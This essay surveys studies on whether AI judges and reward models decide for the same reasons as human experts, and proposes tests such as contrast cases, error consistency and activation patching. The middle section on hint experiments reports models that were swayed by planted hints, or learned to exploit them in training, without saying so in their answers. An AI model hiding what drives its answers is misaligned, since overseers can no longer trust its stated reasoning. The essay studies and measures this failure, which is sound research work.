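Many developers train language models using a reward model, which compares possible answers and predicts which one people would prefer. A reward model in effect emulates the people whose comparisons it was trained on, but it can choose the same answers for different reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how closely its reasons match theirs.

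They used HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons in which experts had explained their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific reasons, and the researchers kept comparisons with between three and seven. The model under test chose an answer and listed five reasons of its own. A further model scored how well these matched the experts' reasons, from 0 for no match to 1 for a full one, and could use each reason only once. The result for each comparison is

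total score of the matched reasons / number of human reasons

and the average over all comparisons is called rationale consistency.

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Experts preferred the second of two responses, mainly because the first left out the product's name and was too long. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini made the same choice. o3 identified both faults and matched three of the experts' four reasons. o3-mini matched none of them and instead cited the second response's emojis and its heading, which labeled the ads as under 100 characters.

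None of the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored much above 0.4. o3 and o3-mini agreed with the experts about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. A perfect score is not always possible, since a list of five reasons can match at most five out of seven. Two careful people might also give different reasons for the same choice, so a low score doesn't prove that a model judged badly.

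Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with two different rewards. The outcome-only reward was 1 for the experts' verdict and 0 for the other one. The combined reward multiplied this by a score for the model's reasons, so a model earned nothing for a wrong verdict, or for a right one with no matching reasons. To calculate the score, they went down the model's list and, at each matching reason, noted the share of the list so far that matched. They added these shares and divided by the number of human reasons. If the experts gave four reasons and the model's first and third match, the score is

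(1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42

If the model's third and fourth reasons match instead, the score is (1/3 + 2/4) / 4 = 0.21. A model therefore scores higher when it lists the experts' reasons first.

Outcome-only training lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while combined training raised it to 0.37. The two methods taught the right verdicts about equally well during training, but the outcome-only model's reasons became worse. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

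The results on unfamiliar material were mixed. On creative writing, which other annotators had judged, combined training raised rationale consistency only from 0.239 to 0.253, although outcome-only training lowered it to 0.168. The improvement in verdicts carried over better. After combined training, the larger model scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 75.7% after outcome-only training. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect subtle differences between answers, it scored 87.1% after combined training and 84.9% after outcome-only training.

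This is a more controlled comparison than Anthropic's, because the two training runs differed only in the reward. But the combined reward also gives the model more information, since it has many grades of success, while the outcome-only reward has just two. The model might have learned to judge better from this extra information without using the reasons it listed. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for its reasons alone, its verdicts contradicted those reasons, so a model can list an expert's reasons without acting on them.

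### Influences missing from the explanation

The reasons people state can differ from the reasons that actually drive their decisions, and researchers have found the same in language models. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favors a certain answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, it was one of the actual reasons for that answer, and the model should mention it in its written reasoning.

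Young describes a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic that used six types of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When models learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning that rewarded only their answers, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions. The share of influential hints that the models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Some recent models thus report these influences much more often than the two in Anthropic's study. However, a keyword count suggests that the models mentioned hints in about 87.5% of their thinking texts but only 28.6% of their final answers.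 A researcher's reviews resemble final answers, so an emulation trained to write them may leave out the influences that its thinking text would have included.

These percentages are rough. In earlier work, Young found that three automatic scoring methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. Planted hints are also unusual, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports similar failures on ordinary questions. Some models had consistent biases that they never mentioned, and some used plainly illogical steps to simplify a problem. Models that think at length before answering did better but still had these faults.

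### What readers think the steps do

Even an explanation that mentions every influence could mislead a reader about which parts mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this with simple arithmetic problems solved by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. They deleted one sentence of a model's reasoning and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one.

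Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about these texts. Every question marked four earlier sentences and asked which one a later sentence depended on. Participants also saw how the later sentence would begin if the model wrote it without the correct earlier sentence. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and nobody got more than 48% right. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

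In one problem, a man runs several sprints of 60 meters, and the model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depended on a remark about breaking the problem down step by step and not, as a reader might expect, on the earlier sentence that gave the distance. Without the remark, the model would have begun to work out what to find first.

Examples like this limit what a developer can learn about reasons from the study. The distance was also in the problem itself, so the model still had it after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. That sentence affected what the model wrote next, but the answer may not have depended on it. Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen-3, so some texts are easier to follow than others. Still, a researcher who finds the argument in her emulation's review convincing has little basis for saying which sentence led to the verdict.

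### Steps borrowed from another problem

If a system improves because it has learned an expert's reasons, it should do worse when trained on irrelevant ones instead. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes to find a path. Some models learned only from correct paths. Others also learned to write the steps of A*, a standard search method that records which squares it considers and which it has finished with. For a third group, the researchers swapped these records between mazes, so the steps had nothing to do with the maze being solved.

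Models trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of the familiar kind, compared with 79.9% for those trained on the proper steps and 83.3% for those trained on swapped steps. In another set of experiments, which used mazes with loops, the researchers tested the models on an unfamiliar, cave-like type. The model trained on proper steps solved 62.1% of these mazes, and the model trained on swapped steps solved 95.4%, although none of the steps it wrote were valid for the maze.

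The models clearly benefited from writing steps, but apparently not from what the steps contained. The extra tokens may give a model more room to compute, regardless of their content. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that it matters more for the steps to be consistent in form than correct. When they swapped only some of the records, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped proportion grew.

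Training that rewarded correct paths did not improve the steps either. It raised the share of new mazes with loops solved by the model that had learned proper steps for such mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%. But the share of that model's correct paths that came with valid steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Larger models can show the same pattern. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a question-answering experiment in which models trained on incorrect steps outperformed those trained on correct ones. These results are a good reason to compare training on Anthropic's explanations with training on irrelevant ones. They don't show that Anthropic's explanations were irrelevant to Claude's conduct, since explaining why blackmail is wrong is very different from listing squares in a maze.

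### When relevant steps do matter

In September 2026, Puduppully and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the maze study, reported that relevant steps can matter a great deal on harder problems. They trained small models on artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of organs in each animal in a salt marsh. A program generated the problems, so it could also check whether every step used the right quantities. The researchers trained the models on problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones.

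| Steps in the training data | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Swapped with another problem's | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 43.5% | 27.8% |

The model trained on correct steps solved most of the longer problems, while the models trained on swapped steps did hardly better than a program that always answered zero, which would be right about 15% of the time. Swapped steps were even slightly worse than no steps, unlike in the mazes. Most of the swapped-step model's success on familiar problems came from short ones, which it could apparently solve without help from the text.

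This is partly the result a developer would hope for, because the model trained on correct steps still solved most problems of lengths it had never seen. But correct steps seem to have helped mainly because the problems were long, not because their lengths were new. On problems with 15 operations, the longest in the training data, the model trained on correct steps scored 98.8% and the one trained on swapped steps scored 19.9%, a gap of 79 percentage points. The gap narrowed to 67 points at 20 operations and 41 at 23. It is unclear why mazes gave the opposite result, but together the two studies suggest that the value of relevant steps depends on the task.

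However, the steps didn't have to be readable. Scrambling the first 10% of sentences kept the right words and numbers but put them in a meaningless order. The model trained on the result learned to write similar nonsense before its orderly steps. It did as well as the model trained on correct steps, although none of its solutions could pass the check. A text can therefore help a model reach an answer without giving a reader a valid argument for it.

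The model trained only on correct steps also became less reliable as the problems grew longer. Invalid steps accompanied 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. In nearly half of those cases, the program could not read the steps. In most of the others, the arithmetic was correct but a step used the wrong quantities. The program compares quantities, not their values, so it rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if the resulting number is right. Even allowing for that strictness, a developer who checked the steps only on familiar problems would have trusted them too much on longer ones.

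Puduppully and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned to select what was relevant. Its solutions almost never included an unnecessary quantity, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. But its training solutions had no unnecessary quantities either, and models trained on solutions that calculated everything also calculated everything. The original problems always asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. When the researchers changed the question to ask for another quantity in the same problem, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more distracting details. Nearly all the extra steps belonged to the chain that led to the original question.

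The model still selected correctly most of the time, so it had learned more than a fixed routine. But some of its apparent judgment about relevance came from the way people had written its examples. A researcher's reviews also tend to discuss only what matters to her. An emulation trained on them may write equally focused reviews of new proposals without working out which features she would care about.

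## How to test whether the reasons match

The most direct way to find out what a judge relies on is to change a case and see whether the judgment changes. Developers can also compare two judges' mistakes or written reasons, or alter the model itself.

### Changing one thing at a time

A contrast case is a test question in which one consideration changes while the others stay fixed. In the running example, a developer could start with the proposal to test a method on secret tasks, whose authors promise to abandon the method above a certain failure rate. One edit keeps the tests but removes the promise, so the work will continue whatever the result. A second edit keeps the promise and adds a page of interpretability evidence. If the first edit changes only the researcher's verdict and the second changes only the emulation's, the researcher and the emulation rely on different considerations.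 Steging and colleagues' dedicated test sets and the HANS sentences both worked this way, and both exposed faults that ordinary scores had hidden.

A developer can also change something that shouldn't matter. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of AI-written answers in seven languages, then asked twelve language models to judge the same pairs. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers in each pair, the models kept their verdicts only 64.8% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 87% of theirs.

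A model's verdict can change between orders even if the order didn't affect it. Qwen3-32B favored neither position overall but still changed about a third of its verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues collected only one response per model for each order, so some of these changes may be random variation. A developer should also give each judge some cases twice without editing them, and count an edit as having an effect only if it changes more verdicts than repetition does.

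It is hard to change only one thing about a proposal. Deleting the promise to abandon a method also makes the proposal shorter and its authors seem less careful. The developer can therefore make the same change in several ways, for example by keeping the promise but setting a failure rate that the method could never reach. If the researcher's verdict changes each time, the wording is probably not the cause.

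Changing one feature at a time can also miss considerations that work together. Suppose the researcher excuses a missing threshold if an outside group will decide whether the method has failed. Removing either the threshold or the outside group doesn't change her conclusion, but removing both makes her reject the proposal. Testing ten yes-or-no features separately takes 11 versions of a proposal, while testing every combination takes 1,024, so the developer has to guess which combinations matter.

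### How far new evidence moves a judge

Some considerations change someone's confidence in a conclusion without changing the conclusion itself. Medical schools measure such effects with the script concordance test, which *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes as a way to assess reasoning in ambiguous situations. Students read about a patient and a possible diagnosis, learn one more fact, and rate how it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). For example, they might rate how swelling in one leg changes the likelihood of a blood clot in the lung for a 45-year-old man with chest pain and shortness of breath.

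The answer key comes from a panel of experts, who may disagree. In an example from Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, seven of ten experts choose +2, two choose +1 and one chooses 0. A student gets one point for +2, 2/7 for +1, 1/7 for 0, and nothing for a negative answer.

Wan and colleagues also asked 209 medical students to write down their reasons before answering. The reasons agreed with the experts' for 99.6% of the answers that earned full credit, and were faulty for 99.0% of those that earned none. By these figures, the right shift is excellent evidence of the right reason, at least among medical students. When an item adds only one new fact, there are few ways to reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. But the cases were simple, the researchers had changed or dropped questions on which the experts disagreed, and one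 of them judged all the explanations. The students were also learning medicine from doctors like those on the panel, while an emulation may have learned to judge in a very different way.

An ambiguous question can cause a mismatch. One item asked whether relief from antacids made an endoscopy more or less appropriate for a man with three days of stomach pain. The experts' usual answer was "much less", but many students chose the opposite because they assumed the pain kept coming back. Their written reasons showed this misunderstanding, and the school rewrote the question to say that the man had never had such pain before.

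In 2025, a team led by a different McCoy from the one behind HANS published a script concordance benchmark for language models in *NEJM AI*, with 750 questions from ten medical datasets. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models, earning 67.8% of the available credit. The models equaled or beat students on several exams but did not match senior residents or attending physicians. They chose extreme shifts too often and too rarely answered that a new fact should change nothing. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, reports that o1-preview, which reasons at length, did worse than GPT-4o, the reverse of their usual order on medical tests. Newer models may do better.

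A developer could accidentally exploit a weakness in the scoring. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* found that answering 0 to every question artificially inflates a score. A model that overuses +2 and −2 might therefore score higher just by learning to answer closer to 0. Examiners can include fewer questions whose best answer is 0, but the test then becomes a weaker measure of whether a judge can ignore irrelevant facts.

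Scores also depend on who sits on the panel. In *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, 985 French students had a median score of 69.1 with a panel of 20 residents and 65.4 with a panel of 20 experienced physicians. When the test is for an emulation of one researcher, that researcher is the only panelist. She could divide ten points among the five possible answers to show how sure she is, and the developer could then give partial credit as before.

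Suppose the researcher and the emulation both learn that the team behind a proposal will also publish measurements from inside its model. The researcher's rating changes by 0, because the experiment can still fail in the same ways, while the emulation's changes by +2. This difference would reveal the emulation's shortcut even if both had already approved the proposal. But two judges whose ratings change by the same amount may still have reasoned differently. For example, one judge may connect a swollen leg with a clot in the lung because they know that clots travel through the veins, while another may only remember that textbooks mention the two together.

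### Whether two judges make the same mistakes

Two judges who rely on the same considerations should tend to go wrong on the same cases. Error consistency measures this tendency, after allowing for the overlap that their accuracy alone would produce:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two judges' accuracies, and "observed" is the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong. Kappa is 1 if the judges are always right and wrong on the same cases, and 0 if their mistakes overlap only as much as they would by chance.

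Suppose two judges are each right in 90 of 100 cases. If their mistakes are independent, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If they share two of their ten mistakes, observed agreement is 84% and kappa is 0.02/0.18 = 0.11. If they share nine, observed agreement is 98% and kappa is 0.16/0.18 = 0.89. Accuracy is the same and agreement is high in both cases, but kappa is much higher when the judges make mostly the same mistakes.

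A moderate kappa can arise without any shared reasoning, because some cases are hard for everybody. Suppose both judges always get 80 easy cases out of 100 right, and on the other 20 each independently has a 50% chance of being right. Each is still 90% accurate. They will share about five mistakes, which gives an observed agreement of 90% and a kappa of 0.44. A developer therefore needs a comparison, such as the error consistency between the researcher and other competent reviewers. If the emulation's mistakes match hers no better than the other reviewers' mistakes do, the match isn't evidence that the emulation has learned anything particular to her.

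A low kappa can mislead too. If one judge is 95% accurate and the other 75%, kappa cannot exceed 0.27, even if the second judge is also wrong on every case the first gets wrong. So the measure works best for judges of similar accuracy.

Mikhailov and colleagues found that language models share many mistakes. When one of the five best judges in their study disagreed with the human verdict, another of the five did too 69% of the time, compared with 38% across all comparisons. If all five were equally accurate, this would imply an error consistency of about 0.50. Models from the same family agreed barely more often than models from different families.

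The overlap may have little to do with how the models judged the content. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five models gave the same verdict and the human annotator gave a different one. In more than half of those cases, the models picked one answer where the annotator marked a tie, so a shared tendency to pick a winner may explain many of them. Only one person labeled each comparison, although someone else reviewed the label, so a few of the models' apparent mistakes may be the annotator's.

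Error consistency requires known answers, which research rarely supplies quickly. Without them, a developer can replace p₁ and p₂ with the judges' approval rates, which gives Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high, since two reviewers who each approve 90% of proposals at random will agree on 82% of them. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the best of 21 judge models matched the reference verdicts on 84.9% of comparisons in a standard test, but its kappa was only 0.51. Three models in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) mostly agreed that answers did not belong in a certain category, but disagreed about which few did. Kappa makes verdict agreement more informative, but comparing the judges' mistakes still requires known answers.

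### Comparing written reasons

Another way to compare two judges is to compare the reasons they give. Wang and colleagues did this when they scored reward models against experts' explanations. The method can reveal considerations that nobody had thought to test, but it compares only stated reasons.

Mikhailov and colleagues collected verdicts and written reasons from people and models. They gave annotators 390 of the models' explanations, without the question or the answers, and asked which answer each explanation supported. When a model's verdict was wrong, annotators inferred that verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from only 2%. Checking that an explanation supports its verdict will therefore catch very few wrong verdicts.

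Comparing the models' explanations with the human reasons was more informative. The models scored 36 to 39 out of 100 on an automatic measure of how much of the human reasoning an explanation covered when their verdicts were right, and 21 to 23 when they were wrong. The researchers did not check this measure against people's opinions, and they warn that such measures can give higher scores for similar wording than for similar reasoning.

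Having people match the reasons is safer but still difficult. Annotators in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many cultures, agreed well on whether an answer was right (kappa 0.80) but less well on which of 13 kinds of error it contained (kappa 0.41). A developer who compares reasons should have at least two people match them separately, and should report how often they agree.

Researchers can look for the words a model's verdict depends on instead of asking the model for its reasons. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) applies this approach to a model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. A program selects short passages from the facts of a case and tests them in two ways. The model's confidence should stay about the same when it is given only those passages, and fall when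 it is given everything else. The better of two selection methods scored 0.61 on the first test and 0.78 on the second, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random selection.

A legal expert then read the passages each method had selected from ten cases in which the court had found a violation. Seven of the ten sets from the better method, and nine of the ten from the other, neither supported that finding nor gave enough information to reach it. Many passages were fragments such as "the city . 6 . on an", while a second expert, working independently, chose whole paragraphs.

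Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from a lawyer's. They may well be right, since such fragments could hardly be used to defend a verdict. But the selection methods may have split up more sensible passages. Different automatic tests gave conflicting results about which method was better, and the assessment rests on one expert's reading of ten cases. The study is stronger evidence that passages can pass the automatic tests and still be useless as reasons.

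People checking the reasoning can also miss errors in it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI judgment each about a moral situation, along with the model's reasoning, which in some cases contained planted errors. People who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error (correlation −0.29). They reported an error in 69% of the texts that contained a contradiction but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. Confident wording lowered the overall reporting rate from 47% to 41%.

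Park and colleagues say that their results do not show that agreement makes people careless. Participants answered the question about errors first, so noticing an error may have made them agree less. Either way, it is risky to ask the researcher whether her emulation's reasons are sound, because she will agree with most of its verdicts. Hiding the verdicts would not be enough, since readers can usually infer them from the reasons. Somebody could split both sets of reviews into separate statements, remove the confident wording and have other people match the statements across the two sets.

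An explicit checklist may also help. When Park and colleagues asked language models to find the same errors, the models detected 31% of the missing steps with a general question and 79% with a question that listed the possible types of error, without more false alarms. A checklist for reviews could cover whether the emulation addressed each consideration the researcher has mentioned before.

### Changing the model from inside

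All these tests work from outside the model. A developer who can also read and alter the emulation's internal activity (the numbers it computes between reading a proposal and giving a verdict) can run a more direct experiment, called activation patching. The developer runs the emulation on two versions of a proposal, one with interpretability evidence and one without, and records its activity on the first. The developer then runs it on the second version again, but replaces part of its activity with the recorded numbers. If the verdict changes from rejection to approval, it depends on something carried by that part of the activity.

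A developer can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the emulation's activity whether a proposal's experiment could fail. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the emulation might not use it to reach its verdict, just as BERT seems not to have used information about the subjects of sentences. Patching goes further by testing whether the information affects the verdict. It can also help locate the steps between the two by showing at which stage a replacement begins to affect the verdict.

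The recorded numbers may encode more than the developer intended. For example, proposals with interpretability evidence also tend to use more technical vocabulary and come from certain laboratories, so the replacement may transfer those features too. Activity labeled "could fail" might actually respond to any promise containing a number. To check, the developer has to try many differently worded proposals, which again raises the problem of designing good contrast cases.

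If a replacement changes nothing, the emulation may still use the feature, because the same information can reach the verdict by another route. Mixing activity from two proposals may also put the model in a state that no real proposal would produce, so its response could be weak evidence of how it normally works.

A more basic limit is that nobody can patch the researcher. Patching can show that an emulation depends on interpretability evidence, but only her verdicts and explanations can show whether she does. Patching is most useful after other tests have found a disagreement, when the developer wants to find its cause or check whether retraining removed it.

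### A test for the emulated reviewer

In the running example, the developer wants to know whether including an experiment that could fail affects both the emulation's and the researcher's judgments of a proposal. The developer collects 100 proposals that nobody has published or discussed in public, so that the emulation can't recall the researcher's opinion of them. An assistant prepares four versions of each proposal. One has both an experiment that could fail and interpretability evidence, one has only the experiment, one has only the evidence, and one has neither.

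The researcher reads one randomly chosen version of each of the 100 proposals, 25 of each type. Because she sees only one version of each, she can't guess what the assistant changed. She writes her reasons for each one, then her verdict, and gives both to a third party before anyone runs the emulation. This way, she can't adjust her opinion after seeing the emulation's, and the developer can't adjust the emulation after seeing hers. The emulation then judges the same versions.

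The results might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Researcher approves | Emulation approves |
|---|---|---|
| Could fail, with interpretability evidence | 92% | 96% |
| Could fail, without interpretability evidence | 88% | 32% |
| Could not fail, with interpretability evidence | 12% | 68% |
| Could not fail, without interpretability evidence | 4% | 4% |

To measure the effect of including an experiment that could fail, the developer compares versions of a proposal that differ only in that respect. Including one raises the researcher's approval rate by 92 − 12 = 80 points when the proposal has interpretability evidence and by 88 − 4 = 84 points when it doesn't, an average of 82. It raises the emulation's approval rate by an average of 28 points. Interpretability evidence raises the researcher's approval rate by an average of 6 points and the emulation's by 64. The two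 judges could agree on at most 98% of the 50 proposals that have both features or neither, and on at most 44% of the 50 that have only one.

The researcher's 6 points have a margin of error of about 11 points, so she may ignore interpretability evidence, or it may influence her a little without her noticing. The test can distinguish her from this emulation but can't precisely measure how much the evidence influences her.

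To set a ceiling, the researcher judges 50 of the proposals again a month or more later. Studies with many raters can use the agreement between them instead. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings correlated 0.967 on average, so noise in the human ratings was unlikely to explain why models disagreed with them. But an emulation of one person needs that person's own consistency. Suppose she repeats 45 of her 50 verdicts, or 90%. If she has a settled opinion of each proposal and departs from it at random with probability *e*, then

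2e(1 − e) = 0.10

so *e* is about 5.3%. An emulation that always gave her settled opinion would match about 95% of her verdicts, while one that was also as erratic as she is would match 90%. A score of 95% could therefore be as good as possible. With only 50 repeats, her true consistency could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, so the ceiling is approximate too.

The number of proposals needed depends on how large a drop in agreement the developer wants to detect. Suppose agreement is 95% when the two features coincide and lower when they separate. The table shows how many proposals give an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

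| Agreement when features separate | Proposals of each kind | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 49 | 98 |
| 85% | 141 | 282 |
| 90% | 435 | 870 |

So the 100 proposals are enough to detect a drop of 20 percentage points. At 20 minutes each, they would take the researcher about 33 hours, and the repeats would take another 17. Detecting a drop of five points would take 290 hours before any repeats, which few researchers would agree to. Smaller tests can be very imprecise. In *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, ChatGPT matched the majority of experts on 33 of 40 cases, or 82.5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 68% to 91%.

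The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, so four versions of one proposal can't count as four cases. The emulation can still judge all 400 versions. That would show which edits change its verdict on a particular proposal, without taking more of the researcher's time.

The developer can search her sealed reasons for considerations they didn't suspect. If she often mentions whether a team has a comparison group and the emulation never does, the next round of contrast cases should add or remove one. That round needs new proposals, because she has already seen these. Script concordance questions about the comparison group could show whether it has a small effect that the verdicts would miss. If some of the unedited proposals go ahead and produce results, the developer can also use the sealed verdicts to compare the two judges' mistakes.
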